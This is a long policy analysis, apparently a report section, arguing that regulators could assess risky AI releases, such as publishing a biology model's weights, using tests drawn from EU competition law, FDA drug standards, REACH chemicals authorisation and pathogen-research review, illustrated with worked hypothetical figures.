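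The main argument for setting the threshold above 50% for a risky AI system is that the harm could be large and permanent. In an ordinary merger, consumers may lose about as much from a wrongful refusal as from a wrongful approval, so treating the two errors equally is a sensible default. For a model that could help someone start an epidemic, the two losses are very unlikely to be equal.

### The American drug standard

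American drug law requires companies to provide "substantial evidence" that a new drug is effective. The law defines this as evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations", from which qualified experts could fairly and responsibly conclude that the drug has its claimed effect. From 1938, companies had to show the FDA only that a new drug was safe. Congress added the effectiveness requirement in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States.

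A well-controlled investigation compares patients who get the drug with patients who don't, or with some other suitable control. The researchers have to choose and assign patients to limit bias, often at random, and measure the results reliably. A doctor's report that fifty patients recovered after taking a drug is not enough, because many of them might have recovered anyway. The FDA long took the plural "investigations" to mean that a company normally needed at least two trials. Since 1997 the law has also allowed the FDA to accept one trial with confirmatory evidence. Under accelerated approval, the FDA can accept an early sign of benefit for some serious diseases.

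This standard specifies the kind of study required and sets no probability threshold, such as showing that a drug is more likely than not to work given all the evidence. The Senate committee behind the 1962 wording explained that if qualified experts had tested a drug properly and found that it had the claimed effect, the company should be able to make the claim even if most of the evidence from equally good studies pointed the other way. The aim was to keep out claims that rested on impressions and testimonials, not to make the FDA settle every scientific disagreement.

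The probability that a drug works after passing a trial depends on how many of the drugs tested are effective. Suppose a trial passes 80% of effective drugs and 2.5% of useless ones. If 50 out of 100 drugs tested are effective, 40 effective drugs and about one useless drug will pass, so a drug that passes is 97% likely to work. If only 10 are effective, eight effective drugs and about two useless ones will pass, and the probability is 78%. Requiring drugs in the second group to pass two independent trials would raise the probability to 99%.

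Requiring a fixed kind of study has practical advantages. A company knows what it has to do before it spends the money, and the company and the FDA do not have to agree on how promising the drug looked at the start. The FDA can judge whether a trial had a proper control group much more easily than whether a claim is 78% or 85% likely to be true. A fixed requirement also makes it harder for officials to keep raising the standard during a review.

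But a good trial proves only the effect it measured. The FDA still has to judge whether the drug is safe and whether its benefits outweigh its risks, whatever kind of study was done. An AI regulator could likewise require controlled studies as evidence of the benefit, then use the threshold formula to decide whether the benefit is certain enough to justify the risk.

A developer that says its model speeds up vaccine design could give the model to a random selection of willing laboratories and compare their progress with that of the rest. The results would be much better evidence than the model's high score on a biology exam. This kind of trial would not work for every claim, because some benefits may take ten years to appear, or appear only when most laboratories have the model. Legislators would have to decide whether to accept weaker evidence for such benefits or not count them.

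## Whose benefit counts, and how much must reach the people at risk

A controlled trial can show that laboratories with an AI model design vaccines faster, but not who will get the vaccines or whether those people are the ones the model puts at risk. Competition law deals with this through the fair-share condition, which requires that the harmed consumers end up no worse off. The condition also appears in the guidelines on dominant firms that the European Commission (2026) issued in September.

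### How much of a saving reaches buyers

Suppose two firms make the same machine part for €100 each, and competition keeps the price at €116. They then agree to run their factories as one business. With no rival left, they could charge €8 more, but the agreement also cuts the cost of each part by €10. (A complete monopoly would fail the condition on eliminating competition too, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.)

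Customers buy 148 − *P* parts at a price of *P* euros. If each part costs *c* to make, the firms' profit is (*P* − *c*)(148 − *P*), which is highest when *P* = (148 + *c*)/2. The best price is €124 at the old cost of €100 and €119 at the new cost of €90. The firms save €10 a part but lower the price by only €5, because a monopolist facing linear demand passes on half of any saving. Buyers still pay €3 more than before the agreement, so it fails the fair-share condition. The firms would have to save €16 a part for buyers to break even.

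The firms sell 29 parts instead of 32, but their total profit rises from €512 to €841, while buyers lose about €92. If the law required only that total gains exceed total losses, the agreement would pass.

The share can differ from half. The European Commission expects firms to pass on more when they still have strong rivals, and when lower prices attract many more sales. Customers may get nothing from a fixed-cost saving, such as closing an idle production line, because it doesn't change the most profitable price. An AI developer that points to a hospital's savings has the same difficulty, because the hospital may keep the money.

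### Washing machines and cleaner air

Buyers can also benefit as members of the public. In 1997, manufacturers agreed to stop making and importing most of the least efficient washing machines. The participating firms came to control about 95% of the European market. The European Commission's *Decisión de la Comisión de 24 de enero de 1999* (2000), usually known as CECED after the manufacturers' association, exempted the agreement until the end of 2001.

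The agreement took cheap models off the market, and upgrading one would add about €6 to €60 to its production cost. But buyers would recover the extra cost through lower electricity bills within 9 to 40 months, and a machine lasted 12 years on average. Those savings alone looked like a fair share. The Commission also estimated that reduced pollution from power stations would be worth more than seven times the extra purchase cost to society as a whole, and added that this would give users a fair share even if buyers gained nothing individually.

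Firms that want to count benefits to the public can cite that remark, but it is weak support because the result didn't depend on it. The seven-to-one ratio also doesn't show who gets the benefit. The models to be withdrawn made up about a tenth of sales. Suppose only the tenth of households that would have bought them pay more, and all households share the cleaner air equally. These households then get back only about 70 cents in cleaner air for each extra euro they pay. They gain overall only because their electricity bills are lower.

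### Card fees

With washing machines, most of the people who paid were also among those who gained. The European Court of Justice's *MasterCard and Others v Commission* (2014) dealt with two much more distinct groups, shops and cardholders. When a customer pays by card, the shop's bank pays a fee to the customer's bank. MasterCard set default fees, which kept up the price shops paid to accept cards. MasterCard and several banks argued that the European Commission should have given more weight to the benefits for cardholders.

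The Court agreed that a card system's benefits to both cardholders and shops are relevant. But nobody had proved that the fees brought shops any appreciable benefit, and without that proof, gains for cardholders alone could not justify the harm to shops. The Court thought this especially clear where the two groups are not substantially the same people.

Under another, more lenient passage in the judgment, the gains to both sides together might have been enough if the shops had received appreciable benefits, even ones too small to cover their losses. Suppose the fees cost shops €10 million and bring cardholders €15 million in benefits. If shops get nothing, the fees fail. If the fees also bring shops €2 million in extra business, and that counts as appreciable, the benefits total €17 million and the fees might pass, although shops are still €8 million worse off. Lawyers still disagree about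 how broadly the passage applies, because the Court was discussing the benefit condition, not the fair-share condition.

### The price of a better chicken

Dutch supermarkets, poultry farmers and meat processors planned to replace all regular supermarket chicken with the "Chicken of Tomorrow". The birds would live for 45 days instead of 40 and have slightly more space. The Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM) rejected the plan in 2015.

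*Valuing Sustainability* (van der Veer, 2015) describes how the ACM reached its figures. It asked more than 1,600 consumers to choose between chicken products with different prices and standards. Someone who chooses better-treated chicken at €10 a kilo over ordinary chicken at €8, for example, must value the better treatment at €2 or more. The ACM estimated from these choices that consumers would be willing to pay an extra 82 cents a kilo for all the improvements together. The improvements would cost €1.46 a kilo, and the ACM assumed that consumers would pay all of it, so they would lose 64 cents on every kilo.

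This method produces a clear answer, but the chickens' welfare counts only as much as shoppers will pay for it. As van der Veer points out, a worthwhile agreement may fail simply because consumers know little about the problem it addresses. Watson's *Measuring Environmental Benefits in Competition Cases* (2021) gives the example of someone who buys detergent with little idea of its carbon footprint or how much microplastic it releases.

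The same method would be a poor way to measure harm to people who don't use an AI system. A survey might find that a model's subscribers would each pay €1 a month for safeguards that protect strangers. That amount measures how much the subscribers care about strangers, and may have little to do with how much danger the strangers are in. A regulator would have to assess the risk directly, or at least survey the people who bear it.

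ACM's *Welfare of today's chicken and that of the 'Chicken of Tomorrow'* found that companies had started their own welfare schemes after the ACM rejected the plan, and that welfare standards for supermarket chicken had come to exceed those in the plan. But the ACM was assessing its own decision, and the finding doesn't show whether the plan would have improved conditions sooner.

### Whether the people harmed must be fully compensated

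In *What is a fair share for consumers in Article 101(3) TFEU?*, the ACM later argued for a more generous test. It concludes from the MasterCard and GlaxoSmithKline cases that benefits to consumers other than those harmed can count towards a fair share. It also concludes that those harmed need not get full compensation, as long as they get appreciable objective advantages.

The European Commission took a stricter position in its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors. It accepts that buyers may benefit from using a better product, or may value what their purchase does for others, as when they pay more for furniture to protect forests. It also accepts "collective benefits", which reach a wider group whether or not buyers care about them. But firms can count collective benefits only if the buyers substantially overlap with the people who benefit, or are part of that group. Even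 then, only the buyers' share counts, and that share plus their other benefits must outweigh the harm to them.

Drivers who pay more for cleaner fuel also breathe cleaner air. But people who buy clothes made from sustainably grown cotton usually live far from the fields, so they get nothing from lower water and fertiliser use there. The benefits near the fields count only as far as the buyers are willing to pay for them. Under the ACM's reading, however, those benefits might justify a price rise that left buyers somewhat worse off, provided the buyers also got something appreciable, such as better clothes.

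The law firm Slaughter and May's *European Commission clarifies sustainability rules in revised Horizontal Guidelines* describes both the ACM and the UK's competition authority as more ambitious than the Commission on this point. According to Conventus Law, the Commission believes it has gone as far as the law allows. Even BEUC (2022), which represents consumers and wanted the other conditions kept strict, saw room for a "nuanced interpretation" of fair share.

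The MasterCard passage about shops that receive a partial benefit gives the ACM's view some support. But the Court was describing what might have justified fees that failed the exemption test, so it is hard to treat the passage as decisive.

### Canada's efficiencies defence

Canada went much further and allowed some mergers that made customers worse off. Its efficiencies defence protected an anti-competitive merger when the firms' efficiency gains outweighed the harm (Competition Bureau, 2023). The law firm Osler connects the defence with the Competition Act's stated purpose of encouraging competition "in order to promote the efficiency and adaptability of the Canadian economy" (*Supreme Court of Canada's Tervita decision*).

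The defence had its first big test when Superior Propane bought its main rival, ICG, in 1998. Canada's Competition Tribunal found that the merger would save about C$29 million a year, but that higher prices would transfer about C$40 million a year from customers to the merged firm and its shareholders. The Tribunal at first treated this transfer as neutral, because shareholders gained what customers lost. The main loss it counted was about C$3 million a year from sales that would no longer take place at the higher prices, and it cleared the merger. After an appeal court told it to reconsider, the Tribunal also counted the part of the transfer that came from poor households, and cleared the merger again.

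The savings were far smaller in Tervita, a case about hazardous-waste landfills. They came to half of one person's annual salary, according to The Litigator. *Supreme Court of Canada Allows Challenged Merger to Proceed on Efficiency Grounds*, by Bodrug, Tingley and colleagues, explains that the company had bought a site that would probably have become its only competitor within 27 months. In 2015 the Supreme Court of Canada agreed that the merger would substantially prevent competition, but still allowed it.

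They were enough because the government's competition commissioner had the burden of proving the harm and had not quantified it. Law Times' *No more than marginal efficiency gains required for efficiencies defence to apply* reports that the Court therefore gave the measurable harm a weight of zero, and the commissioner had proved no other harm. A similar rule for AI that ignored unquantified harm would permit almost anything, because a developer can count its customers' savings much more easily than a regulator can estimate the chance of an epidemic.

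Parliament repealed the defence for mergers in December 2023, and the repeal for other agreements took effect a year later. The Competition Bureau said that the defence had allowed mergers that harmed Canadians. Fan and Malo (2023), in *Bill C-56*, report another objection from the government's consultation: competition itself makes an economy more efficient in the long run, so a competition law that permits anti-competitive mergers undermines its own purpose. *Trudeau's much-hyped competition law reform to result in little change* (Martinez and Coakley, 2023) reports that no other G-7 country had such a defence, but the former commissioner and two lawyers interviewed for it did not expect the repeal to change much. Firms can still argue that savings will make them compete harder (Tingley and Khandelwal, 2023, *First Set of Major Changes to Canada's Competition Act in Force*).

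### Three possible rules for AI

Legislators could copy Canada's old defence and permit a risky deployment whenever its total benefits exceed its total harms. They could instead require that no affected group suffers a net loss, which is closer to the European Commission's approach. Or they could permit a deployment that harms a group if the developer compensates that group for its loss.

The table applies these rules to a hypothetical release of a biology model. The figures are expected values over the model's lifetime, in millions of euros.

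| Group | Benefit | Harm | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer and its shareholders | 40 | 0 | +40 |
| Laboratories that use the model | 50 | 5 | +45 |
| Patients who get treatment sooner | 30 | 10 | +20 |
| Everyone else at risk | 5 | 35 | −30 |
| Total | 125 | 50 | +75 |

The release passes a total-benefit rule by €75 million. It fails a no-net-loss rule because people who neither use the model nor get the treatments are €30 million worse off. Under a compensation rule, it could pass if the developer paid that group €30 million, which would still leave the developer with €10 million.

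The total-benefit rule leaves the losers worse off unless someone compensates them. Economists often defend the rule by saying that the winners could do so and still come out ahead. In *The Missing Element of Environmental Cost-Benefit Analysis*, the environmental lawyer Coplan (2018) criticizes pollution regulation for leaving such losses uncompensated. When a regulator rejects a rule as too costly, the factory owners save money and the people downwind get the pollution. If those people are poorer than the owners, as he thinks they generally are, the decision moves wealth from poor to rich.

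Compensation works best for harms that are frequent and fairly small, such as fraud. The €35 million of expected harm in the table could instead be a one-in-a-thousand chance of an epidemic that costs €35 billion. A developer with €30 million set aside could cover less than a thousandth of that cost, and no payment would help the people who had died. The developer could instead spend the money on disease monitoring or stocks of protective equipment for the same group, but only if this reduced the expected harm by €30 million.

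The no-net-loss rule depends heavily on how legislators define the groups. If "the public" is a single group, the rule is almost the same as adding up everyone's gains and losses. If each person is a group, nearly every deployment will fail because someone will lose. EU competition law avoids the second problem by looking at consumers in a market as a whole, and the MasterCard judgment shows why shops and cardholders should not be combined. For AI, it would make sense to group people by the risk they bear and the benefits they can expect before any developer applies. Otherwise, developers will define the groups so that the winners' gains offset the losses in each one.

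### Benefits that are widely spread or far in the future

The main objection to a no-net-loss rule is that it undercounts some of the best things AI might do. A medical discovery may help a little in thousands of hospitals, or lead to a treatment ten years later, and the developer may be unable to show which group will benefit. Patients could lose a valuable treatment because the developer could not show that the people at risk from the model would gain enough from it.

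A widely spread benefit counts when it reaches the people at risk. Suppose the biology model will lead to a treatment in ten years that is worth €60 million to the last group in the table. At a discount rate of 3% a year, that is worth about €45 million today, which turns the group's €30 million loss into a €15 million gain. If the treatment has only a 50% chance of appearing, its expected value today is about €22 million, and the group is still €8 million short. In this example, uncertainty reduces the treatment's value more than delay does.

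The developer wouldn't always need exact figures. When no data exist, the European Commission accepts other evidence of collective benefits that shows a clear and more than marginal benefit to the consumers concerned. It considers reports from public authorities and recognised academic organisations particularly useful. For AI, a health agency's estimate of who would get a treatment could serve as similar evidence.

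Harms can be as widespread and as distant as benefits. A regulator that credits a developer with a possible cure in ten years should also count possible misuse of the model that far ahead. People not yet born could benefit from the cure, but a permanent harm would affect them too, and their gains would not help someone who dies in an epidemic next year.

Even so, a no-net-loss rule will block some releases that would do more good than harm overall. This drawback is most serious when the benefits are enormous and the losses small. In those cases, if money can make up for the harm, the developer should be able to afford compensation. If it can't, the developer may have to find a form of release that puts fewer outsiders at risk.

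## Whether a less risky route would give the same benefit

A form of release that puts fewer outsiders at risk may provide most of the benefit. Under the indispensability condition, a developer would have to show that realistic alternatives would provide less benefit. It would get credit only for the benefit the risky release adds beyond the best alternative.

Suppose a developer expects benefits worth 100 from publishing the weights of a biology model, and benefits worth 80 from giving access only to vetted laboratories, through its own servers. Publishing the weights would then add only 20.

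The regulator has to compare harms in the same way. Suppose publication would cause expected harm of 30 and vetted access only 5. Publication then adds 20 in benefits but 25 in harm, so the regulator should refuse it, even though its total benefits of 100 far exceed its total harm of 30. If vetted access would instead cause harm of 15, publication adds only 15 in harm and is worth permitting. A regulator that compared the extra benefit of 20 with the full harm of 30 would wrongly refuse it.

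EU merger law uses a less exact rule. A saving doesn't count if the firms could achieve it "to a similar extent" in a less harmful way, and whether 80% of the saving is similar enough is a matter of judgment.

### The mobile-network mergers

In 2013 Hutchison, the owner of the Irish mobile operator Three, agreed to buy Three's larger rival O2, which would leave Ireland with three networks instead of four. Hutchison argued that running one network would be cheaper than running two. But Three had already agreed to share network infrastructure with Vodafone, and O2 had a similar agreement with Eircom. Operators that share a network may use the same masts or radio equipment, but they still compete for customers.

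The European Commission's *Hutchison 3G UK / Telefonica Ireland* (2014) concluded that the two network-sharing agreements would save at least about as much in network costs as the merger. The merger would probably end both agreements, so Vodafone and Eircom would lose savings that Hutchison had left out of its figures.

Hutchison replied that the merger would cut other costs too, such as marketing, and that all its savings should count unless network sharing could match the total. The Commission instead assessed each kind of saving separately and removed the network savings. This is close to counting 20 instead of 100 in the biology example. The remaining savings failed for a different reason. They were mostly in fixed costs, and customers were unlikely to see lower prices.

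Hutchison also claimed that the merger would bring faster and wider 4G coverage, worth about €36 million to consumers over three years. The Commission thought O2 would have built a comparable network without the merger, because O2 had announced in 2012 that it would invest €200 million in one. Hutchison answered that the announcement was meant to reassure customers and did not bind O2, but produced no document from before the merger talks showing that O2 had planned anything smaller. The Commission concluded that O2 had held back its investment because its owner had decided to sell.

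An AI developer could weaken the alternatives in a similar way, for instance by never building a system for vetted access and then reporting that none exists. A regulator should therefore consider what the developer could have built by the time it applied, as well as what it did build.

The Commission cleared the Irish merger after Hutchison made commitments to protect competition. In Italy, Hutchison wanted to combine its network with WIND's. Wolters Kluwer notes that the Commission again found network sharing to be a practicable alternative, and that the firms' own plans showed total investment falling. The Commission cleared that deal on condition that the firms sold the French company Iliad enough assets to enter the market (Clifford Chance, *European Commission clears WIND and Hutchison joint venture in Italy*, 2016).

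### Whether the alternatives were real

Merging firms complain that the Commission rejects real savings because of alternatives that nobody would have pursued. In Wolters Kluwer's account, firms that had already decided on an investment lost credit for it because they might have cooperated in a way they had never considered. Proving that something won't happen is also harder than suggesting that it might. Lawyers quoted in JD Supra's *Key Takeaways on EU merger control* argue that the Commission should consider whether firms *would* achieve the benefit another way, not whether they *could*.

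This complaint is weak for the Irish network savings, because the operators had already signed both sharing agreements. It is stronger where the Commission relies on an agreement that the firms have not negotiated. Even then, what the firms say they would do isn't conclusive. Suppose a developer would earn €40 million from an unrestricted release and €10 million from vetted access. It may say that it will never offer anything but the unrestricted release. If the regulator accepts this, the developer has made the risky route indispensable just by refusing the safer one. But if the regulator refused the unrestricted release, the developer would have reason to offer vetted access, because it would otherwise earn nothing.

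The European Union's *Efficiencies in Merger Control* (2025) takes the same approach. An alternative counts if it is reasonably practical given how the industry works and would bring the firms some positive value, even if they would prefer the merger or earn more from it. For AI, vetted access would not be a realistic alternative if it lost the developer €5 million and no one else covered the loss.

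The European Commission's 2004 guidelines on agreements also partly solve the problem of proving a negative. Firms must explain why alternatives that seem realistic and much less restrictive would be much less efficient, but they do not have to consider hypothetical ones. An AI regulator could likewise name the alternatives it considers realistic, and the developer would have to show why each one falls short. The developer would still bear the burden of proof, but would not have to rule out every conceivable alternative.

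A merger can sometimes look better than the alternatives. The UK competition authority's *Summary of final report* on the merger of Vodafone's and Three's British businesses concluded that the deal would probably increase competition in the long term if the firms committed to their planned network investment.

### Dangerous chemicals

The EU's chemicals law, REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), applies a similar condition to physical danger. Once the EU puts a substance on its authorisation list, firms need the European Commission's permission to use it after a set date. A firm that shows it can adequately control the risk does not have to prove that the benefits outweigh the risk.

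For some substances, experts cannot determine a level of exposure that has no effect. The European Commission reported this in one plating case involving chromium trioxide, which manufacturers use to plate metal and plastic and which can cause cancer. In such cases, applicants have to show that the socio-economic benefits outweigh the risks and that no suitable alternative substances or technologies exist. The Official Journal of the European Union (2026) gives both reasons for a decision that lets a firm use chromium trioxide to plate plastic car parts until July 2030.

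Two committees at the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), one for risk and one for socio-economic analysis, advise the Commission on each application. Simone Doyle, who heads one of the agency's risk management units, counts 585 uses for which firms had sought permission by mid-2025 (*Authorisation and Restrictions*, 2025). Of these, 55% involved hexavalent chromium, the group of compounds that includes chromium trioxide.

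The Commission has granted most of the applications it has decided and has rarely refused one outright. Some decisions are mixed. For example, the European Commission (2026) granted Egal, an Italian firm, only part of what it requested for chromium trioxide. CDX, a compliance information service, reports that firms have withdrawn some applications and the Commission has refused others.

Firms with good alternatives may never apply, so a high success rate doesn't show that the test is easy. According to Doyle, nobody applied for 27 of the 59 substances on the list. Some firms that used these substances probably switched to something safer, but others may have stopped production or moved it outside the EU.

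The courts have been stricter than the Commission. In 2016 the Commission authorised a company to sell two lead chromate pigments for uses such as road markings. Sweden challenged the decision, arguing that safer pigments were available. In *Sweden v Commission* (2019), the General Court annulled the authorisation because the Commission had granted it without resolving its doubts about alternatives. The Commission had tried to address those doubts by attaching conditions, such as limiting the pigments to uses where substitutes did not perform well enough. The Court held that the applicant must prove that no suitable alternative exists, and that the Commission must refuse authorisation if this remains uncertain. The European Court of Justice upheld the annulment in 2021.

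Two years later, in *Parliament v Commission*, the European Court of Justice annulled most of an authorisation for chromium trioxide. A group of suppliers had applied on behalf of their customers and described the uses so broadly that each use covered many different products. An alternative might work for some of those products but not others, and the Commission had not established that every product lacked one.

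A request to release a general-purpose AI model would raise the same difficulty. The model may be the only good tool for one kind of vaccine research but no better than existing software for writing grant applications. If the regulator assesses "scientific research" as a single use, the vaccine work will justify access for people who don't need the risky capability. The regulator would do better to assess each main use separately.

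Case-by-case review was also too slow for chromium. Doyle says applications far exceeded predictions and the Commission no longer considers authorisation appropriate for these substances. In April 2025 ECHA proposed replacing authorisation with a ban that exempts six categories of use. Firms using the exemptions would have to meet fixed limits on worker exposure and emissions. ECHA planned for its committees to send their opinions to the Commission at the end of 2026, with a decision to follow. Meanwhile, the Commission has extended many existing chromium authorisations to July 2030, according to CDX.

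Under the proposed system, most firms would no longer have to prove that they have no alternative, because the regulator would decide this once for a whole category. This is cheaper and more predictable, but a firm that could easily switch may keep using chromium because its category is allowed to.

### Dangerous pathogen research

In the United States, similar criteria have applied to research that could make pathogens more dangerous. The government paused funding for some of this research in 2014. In December 2017, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) replaced the pause with a framework for reviewing proposals before funding them. The framework covered research expected to create, transfer or use enhanced pathogens that might cause a pandemic.

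A proposal had to meet eight criteria. One was that the potential benefits to society justified the potential risks. Another was that no feasible, "equally efficacious" method could answer the same question with less risk. Other criteria covered scientific quality, the laboratory's ability to work safely and the ethics of the research.

Read literally, the "equally efficacious" standard favors the applicant. A safer method that would provide 80% of the knowledge is not equally efficacious, so the riskier proposal meets this criterion. Reviewers could still reject it when they compared risks and benefits, but only if they remembered to count just the extra 20% as the riskier method's benefit.

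By early 2023, HHS had reviewed only three projects under the framework, too few to show how well the criteria worked. The agency funding the research decided which proposals to refer, and the framework covered only a narrow group of pathogens. In 2023 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the government, recommended defining that group more broadly. The framework also did not cover privately funded research.

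The chemicals system had the opposite problem, because it received more applications than it could handle. For AI, the definition of a risky capability could matter more than the wording of the benefit test. A narrow definition that developers apply to their own models might lead to three reviews in five years, while one that covers every capable model might lead to hundreds.

In May 2024 the White House published a broader policy for all federal agencies that fund such work, effective a year later. The day before it was due to start, President Donald Trump signed an executive order calling for a replacement within 120 days. The order also suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning research that makes pathogens more harmful or transmissible, at least until the new policy was ready. The deadline passed in September 2025 without a replacement. Such a suspension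 is simpler than the 2017 framework because a scientist can't end it by showing that a project is valuable.

### A limit that no benefit can raise

The last condition of the EU exemption test forbids eliminating competition, and it also applies no matter how large the benefits are. The European Commission's September guidelines on dominant firms include the same limit.

Under such a fixed limit, no benefit is large enough to justify the loss of competition. If competition were instead given a very high weight, so that its loss counted as 1,000 units of harm, firms could still justify that loss with 1,001 units of benefit.

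The usual proposal for AI is a ceiling on the probability of serious harm, and British safety regulation provides a model. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the UK's Health and Safety Executive suggests that an activity should not expose a member of the public to more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year. It treats higher risks as unacceptable whatever the benefits, apart from exceptional cases. Below the limit, the operator must still reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. An AI developer could likewise face a fixed ceiling and a duty to use a safer route below it where reasonably practicable.

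The British figure would be far too high for many AI risks. It was designed for people near a hazardous site, whereas a model that could help cause an epidemic puts everyone at risk. In a country of 60 million people, an annual risk of 1 in 10,000 for each person means 6,000 expected deaths a year. The Health and Safety Executive suggests a separate limit for large accidents, of 1 in 5,000 a year for a single event that kills 50 or more people. Even with such a limit, the risks from many permitted deployments could add up to an unacceptable total. If ten models each have an independent 1 in 5,000 chance of causing such an event in a year, the combined chance is about 1 in 500.

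Nobody can yet reliably estimate such small probabilities for a new AI system. Legislators could instead base the limit on something easier to observe, such as test results. They might prohibit the release of any model that, in controlled tests, substantially helps untrained people plan a mass-casualty attack. This rule would be easier to enforce, but the tests might miss some dangers, and the rule might block models that good safeguards could make safe.

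A limit on irreversible releases would be closer to the competition rule. Competition law protects rivalry partly because rivals can correct a firm's mistakes by offering something better. If an agreement ends all rivalry, customers lose that protection. Similarly, people can limit the damage from a mistaken AI deployment only if someone can still withdraw or restrict the system. Legislators could therefore forbid developers to release models above some level of capability in a form that nobody can withdraw. Developers could then not publish the weights of such models, whatever the benefit, but they could still use the exemption test to justify hosted access.

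### What an AI developer would have to rule out

A developer whose release stays below the ceiling would still have to compare it with less risky options. The most obvious are a weaker model, access only for vetted users, staged release and delay. The table gives invented figures for each option, again using the biology model as the example.

| Route | Benefit | Expected harm | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
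| Publish the weights now | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| Release a weaker model | 50 | 2 | 48 |
| Give access to vetted laboratories | 80 | 5 | 75 |
| Start with vetted laboratories, then widen hosted access | 92 | 10 | 82 |
| Publish the weights after a year's delay | 90 | 22 | 68 |

Staged release is the best option, and publishing now would add only 8 in benefits over it, along with 20 in harm. But publishing now looks much better than releasing the weaker model, so a developer that could choose its own comparison would choose the weaker model. The regulator must therefore be able to add options to the developer's list.

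A weaker model might lack the dangerous knowledge or be unable to carry out the riskiest tasks. To justify deploying the stronger model, the developer would have to show that the useful work depends on the missing knowledge or abilities. If laboratories with the weaker model design vaccines just as fast as those with the stronger one in a controlled trial, the risky capability adds nothing to that benefit.

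**Access for vetted users** works best when most of the benefit comes from a fairly small group that can be identified in advance. Anthropic, for example, gave its Mythos Preview model to selected organisations to secure their software. A developer might show that vetting would exclude small hospitals, or that laboratories cannot send confidential patient data to its servers. The regulator should then consider whether a cheaper vetting process or a secure local installation would solve the problem.

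**Staged release** gives the developer a chance to find problems while few people have the system. The developer could object that the benefit depends on many people using the system at once, as it might for one that detects outbreaks from reports across a country. Stages are useful only if the developer will stop when it finds a problem and can still withdraw what it has released. Sharing the weights with a small group first offers little protection, because any member of the group can copy them.

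To rule out delay, the developer would have to show that the benefit lost by waiting is greater than the harm avoided. This is plausible for a model that could help during an epidemic already under way, but much less so when the developer mainly wants to release its model before a competitor does.

If a competitor is about to release something similar, as developers will often argue, their own release adds less harm but also less benefit, because users could get most of the same help from the competitor. The argument also fails if the competitor needs permission from the same regulator, since otherwise each developer could use the other's application to justify its own. It is stronger when the competitor is abroad and the regulator can't stop it, but the developer would still have to show what its own model adds.

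## How often authorities accepted claimed benefits

In competition law, authorities have accepted anywhere from none to a clear majority of claimed benefits, and much of that variation comes from how cases reach them.

### Three ways of deciding

From 1962 to April 2004, firms that wanted an individual exemption had to notify their agreement to the European Commission, which alone could grant one. Notifying also protected them from fines while they waited, so many firms did it. *Block Exemption Regulations and Public Policy* (Or Brook, 2022) puts the backlog at almost 40,000 notifications by 1967.

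The Commission could never issue that many formal decisions, so it closed most cases informally, often with a comfort letter telling the firms that it saw no reason to act. The letters were quicker than decisions, but they didn't bind national courts and gave outsiders little idea of why an agreement was acceptable.

Notification gave the Commission evidence before it decided, because firms had to describe the agreement and argue for it. But firms with something to hide rarely notified their agreements. In its 1999 white paper proposing to abolish the system, the Commission counted only nine decisions in 35 years that prohibited a notified agreement nobody had complained about.

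The Commission's main remedy for the backlog was the block exemption, a regulation that exempts a category of agreements without individual review. The first, for certain distribution agreements, removed almost three-quarters of the waiting cases after 1967. The early regulations listed clauses that firms could use and clauses that would disqualify an agreement. From the mid-1980s, some added a middle group of clauses, which firms had to notify but could treat as exempt unless the Commission objected within six months. An official could usually check a contract against the lists without studying the market.

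The drawback of this speed was that a firm could lose the exemption because one clause differed trivially from the list, so firms rewrote sensible agreements to match the regulation. Critics called this a "straitjacket". From 1999 the Commission dropped the lists of permitted clauses and limited the exemption to firms below a certain market share. Firms got more freedom, but they now had to define their market, which is expensive and leaves a firm near the limit unsure whether it qualifies.

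A firm covered by a block exemption never has to produce evidence that its own agreement has benefits. The Commission can withdraw the exemption from an agreement that turns out not to deserve it, but Brook finds that it has hardly ever done so.

Since May 2004, firms outside the block exemptions have assessed their own agreements. This ended the backlog and the wait for permission. It also keeps the evidence in the firm's files unless an authority investigates or someone sues. Bailey notes that when the Commission reviewed the new system in 2009, it reported "no major difficulties" with firms and authorities applying the exemption directly.

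For an AI release that nobody can withdraw, self-assessment would be the riskiest of the three, because the regulator might see the evidence only after the harm. A block exemption would suit more routine deployments, such as hosted access for vetted laboratories under fixed safeguards. It would also keep the queue short for cases that need individual review.

### Counting the Commission's decisions

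For *The Disappearance of Article 101(3) in the Realm of Regulation 1/2003* (2016), Brook coded more than 800 Commission proceedings on restrictive agreements since 1958, recording whether the exemption came up in each and whether the Commission accepted it. Earlier scholars had mostly studied a few leading cases, whereas Brook gave every proceeding equal weight. Brook's later paper *Priority-Setting as a Double-Edged Sword* used a database running to 2017, with 1,699 enforcement actions by the Commission and five national authorities.

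Her figures for the Commission show a complete reversal in 2004.

| Period | Proceedings where the exemption was argued | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958–1977 | 78 | 33 | 42% |
| 1978–1987 | 97 | 39 | 40% |
| 1988–April 2004 | 154 | 90 | 58% |
| May 2004–2017 | 45 | 0 | 0% |

Before May 2004, the Commission accepted the exemption in 162 of 329 proceedings, or 49%. The exemption succeeded in none of the 45 later cases. Bad luck is unlikely to explain this, because if each of those cases had had a one in ten chance of success, the probability of all 45 failing would be less than 1%.

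The earlier rate of 49% is hard to interpret. Brook counted informal decisions only if the Commission published them or mentioned them in a press release or annual report. The count therefore leaves out other comfort letters, many of which let the agreement go ahead. The Commission also regularly pressed firms to change their terms, so some of the agreements in the 49% won an exemption only after the firms had changed them. In its report for 1980, the Commission said it had refused an individual exemption to an agreement that neither fitted the 1967 block exemption nor had been amended by the firms. It said this was the first such refusal since the regulation took effect.

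### Why the exemption stopped succeeding

One explanation is that the Commission made the test stricter. Before 2004 it considered a wide range of benefits. When Ford and Volkswagen set up a joint venture, for example, the Commission took account of the jobs it would create and the help it would give a poorer region, although it said these would not have been enough alone. Its 2004 guidelines concentrated on economic efficiencies and left much less room for such arguments. Brook points out that the EU courts never fully adopted this narrower reading.

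The other explanation is that the Commission stopped looking at good agreements. Under notification, it had to review whatever agreements firms submitted. Once notification ended, it could choose its cases, and it chose mostly price fixing, market sharing and similar conduct. Suppose that 60 of every 100 agreements deserve an exemption. An authority that examines all 100 and makes no mistakes has an acceptance rate of 60%. If it examines only the ten worst, its acceptance rate is zero, even though the test and the agreements are the same.

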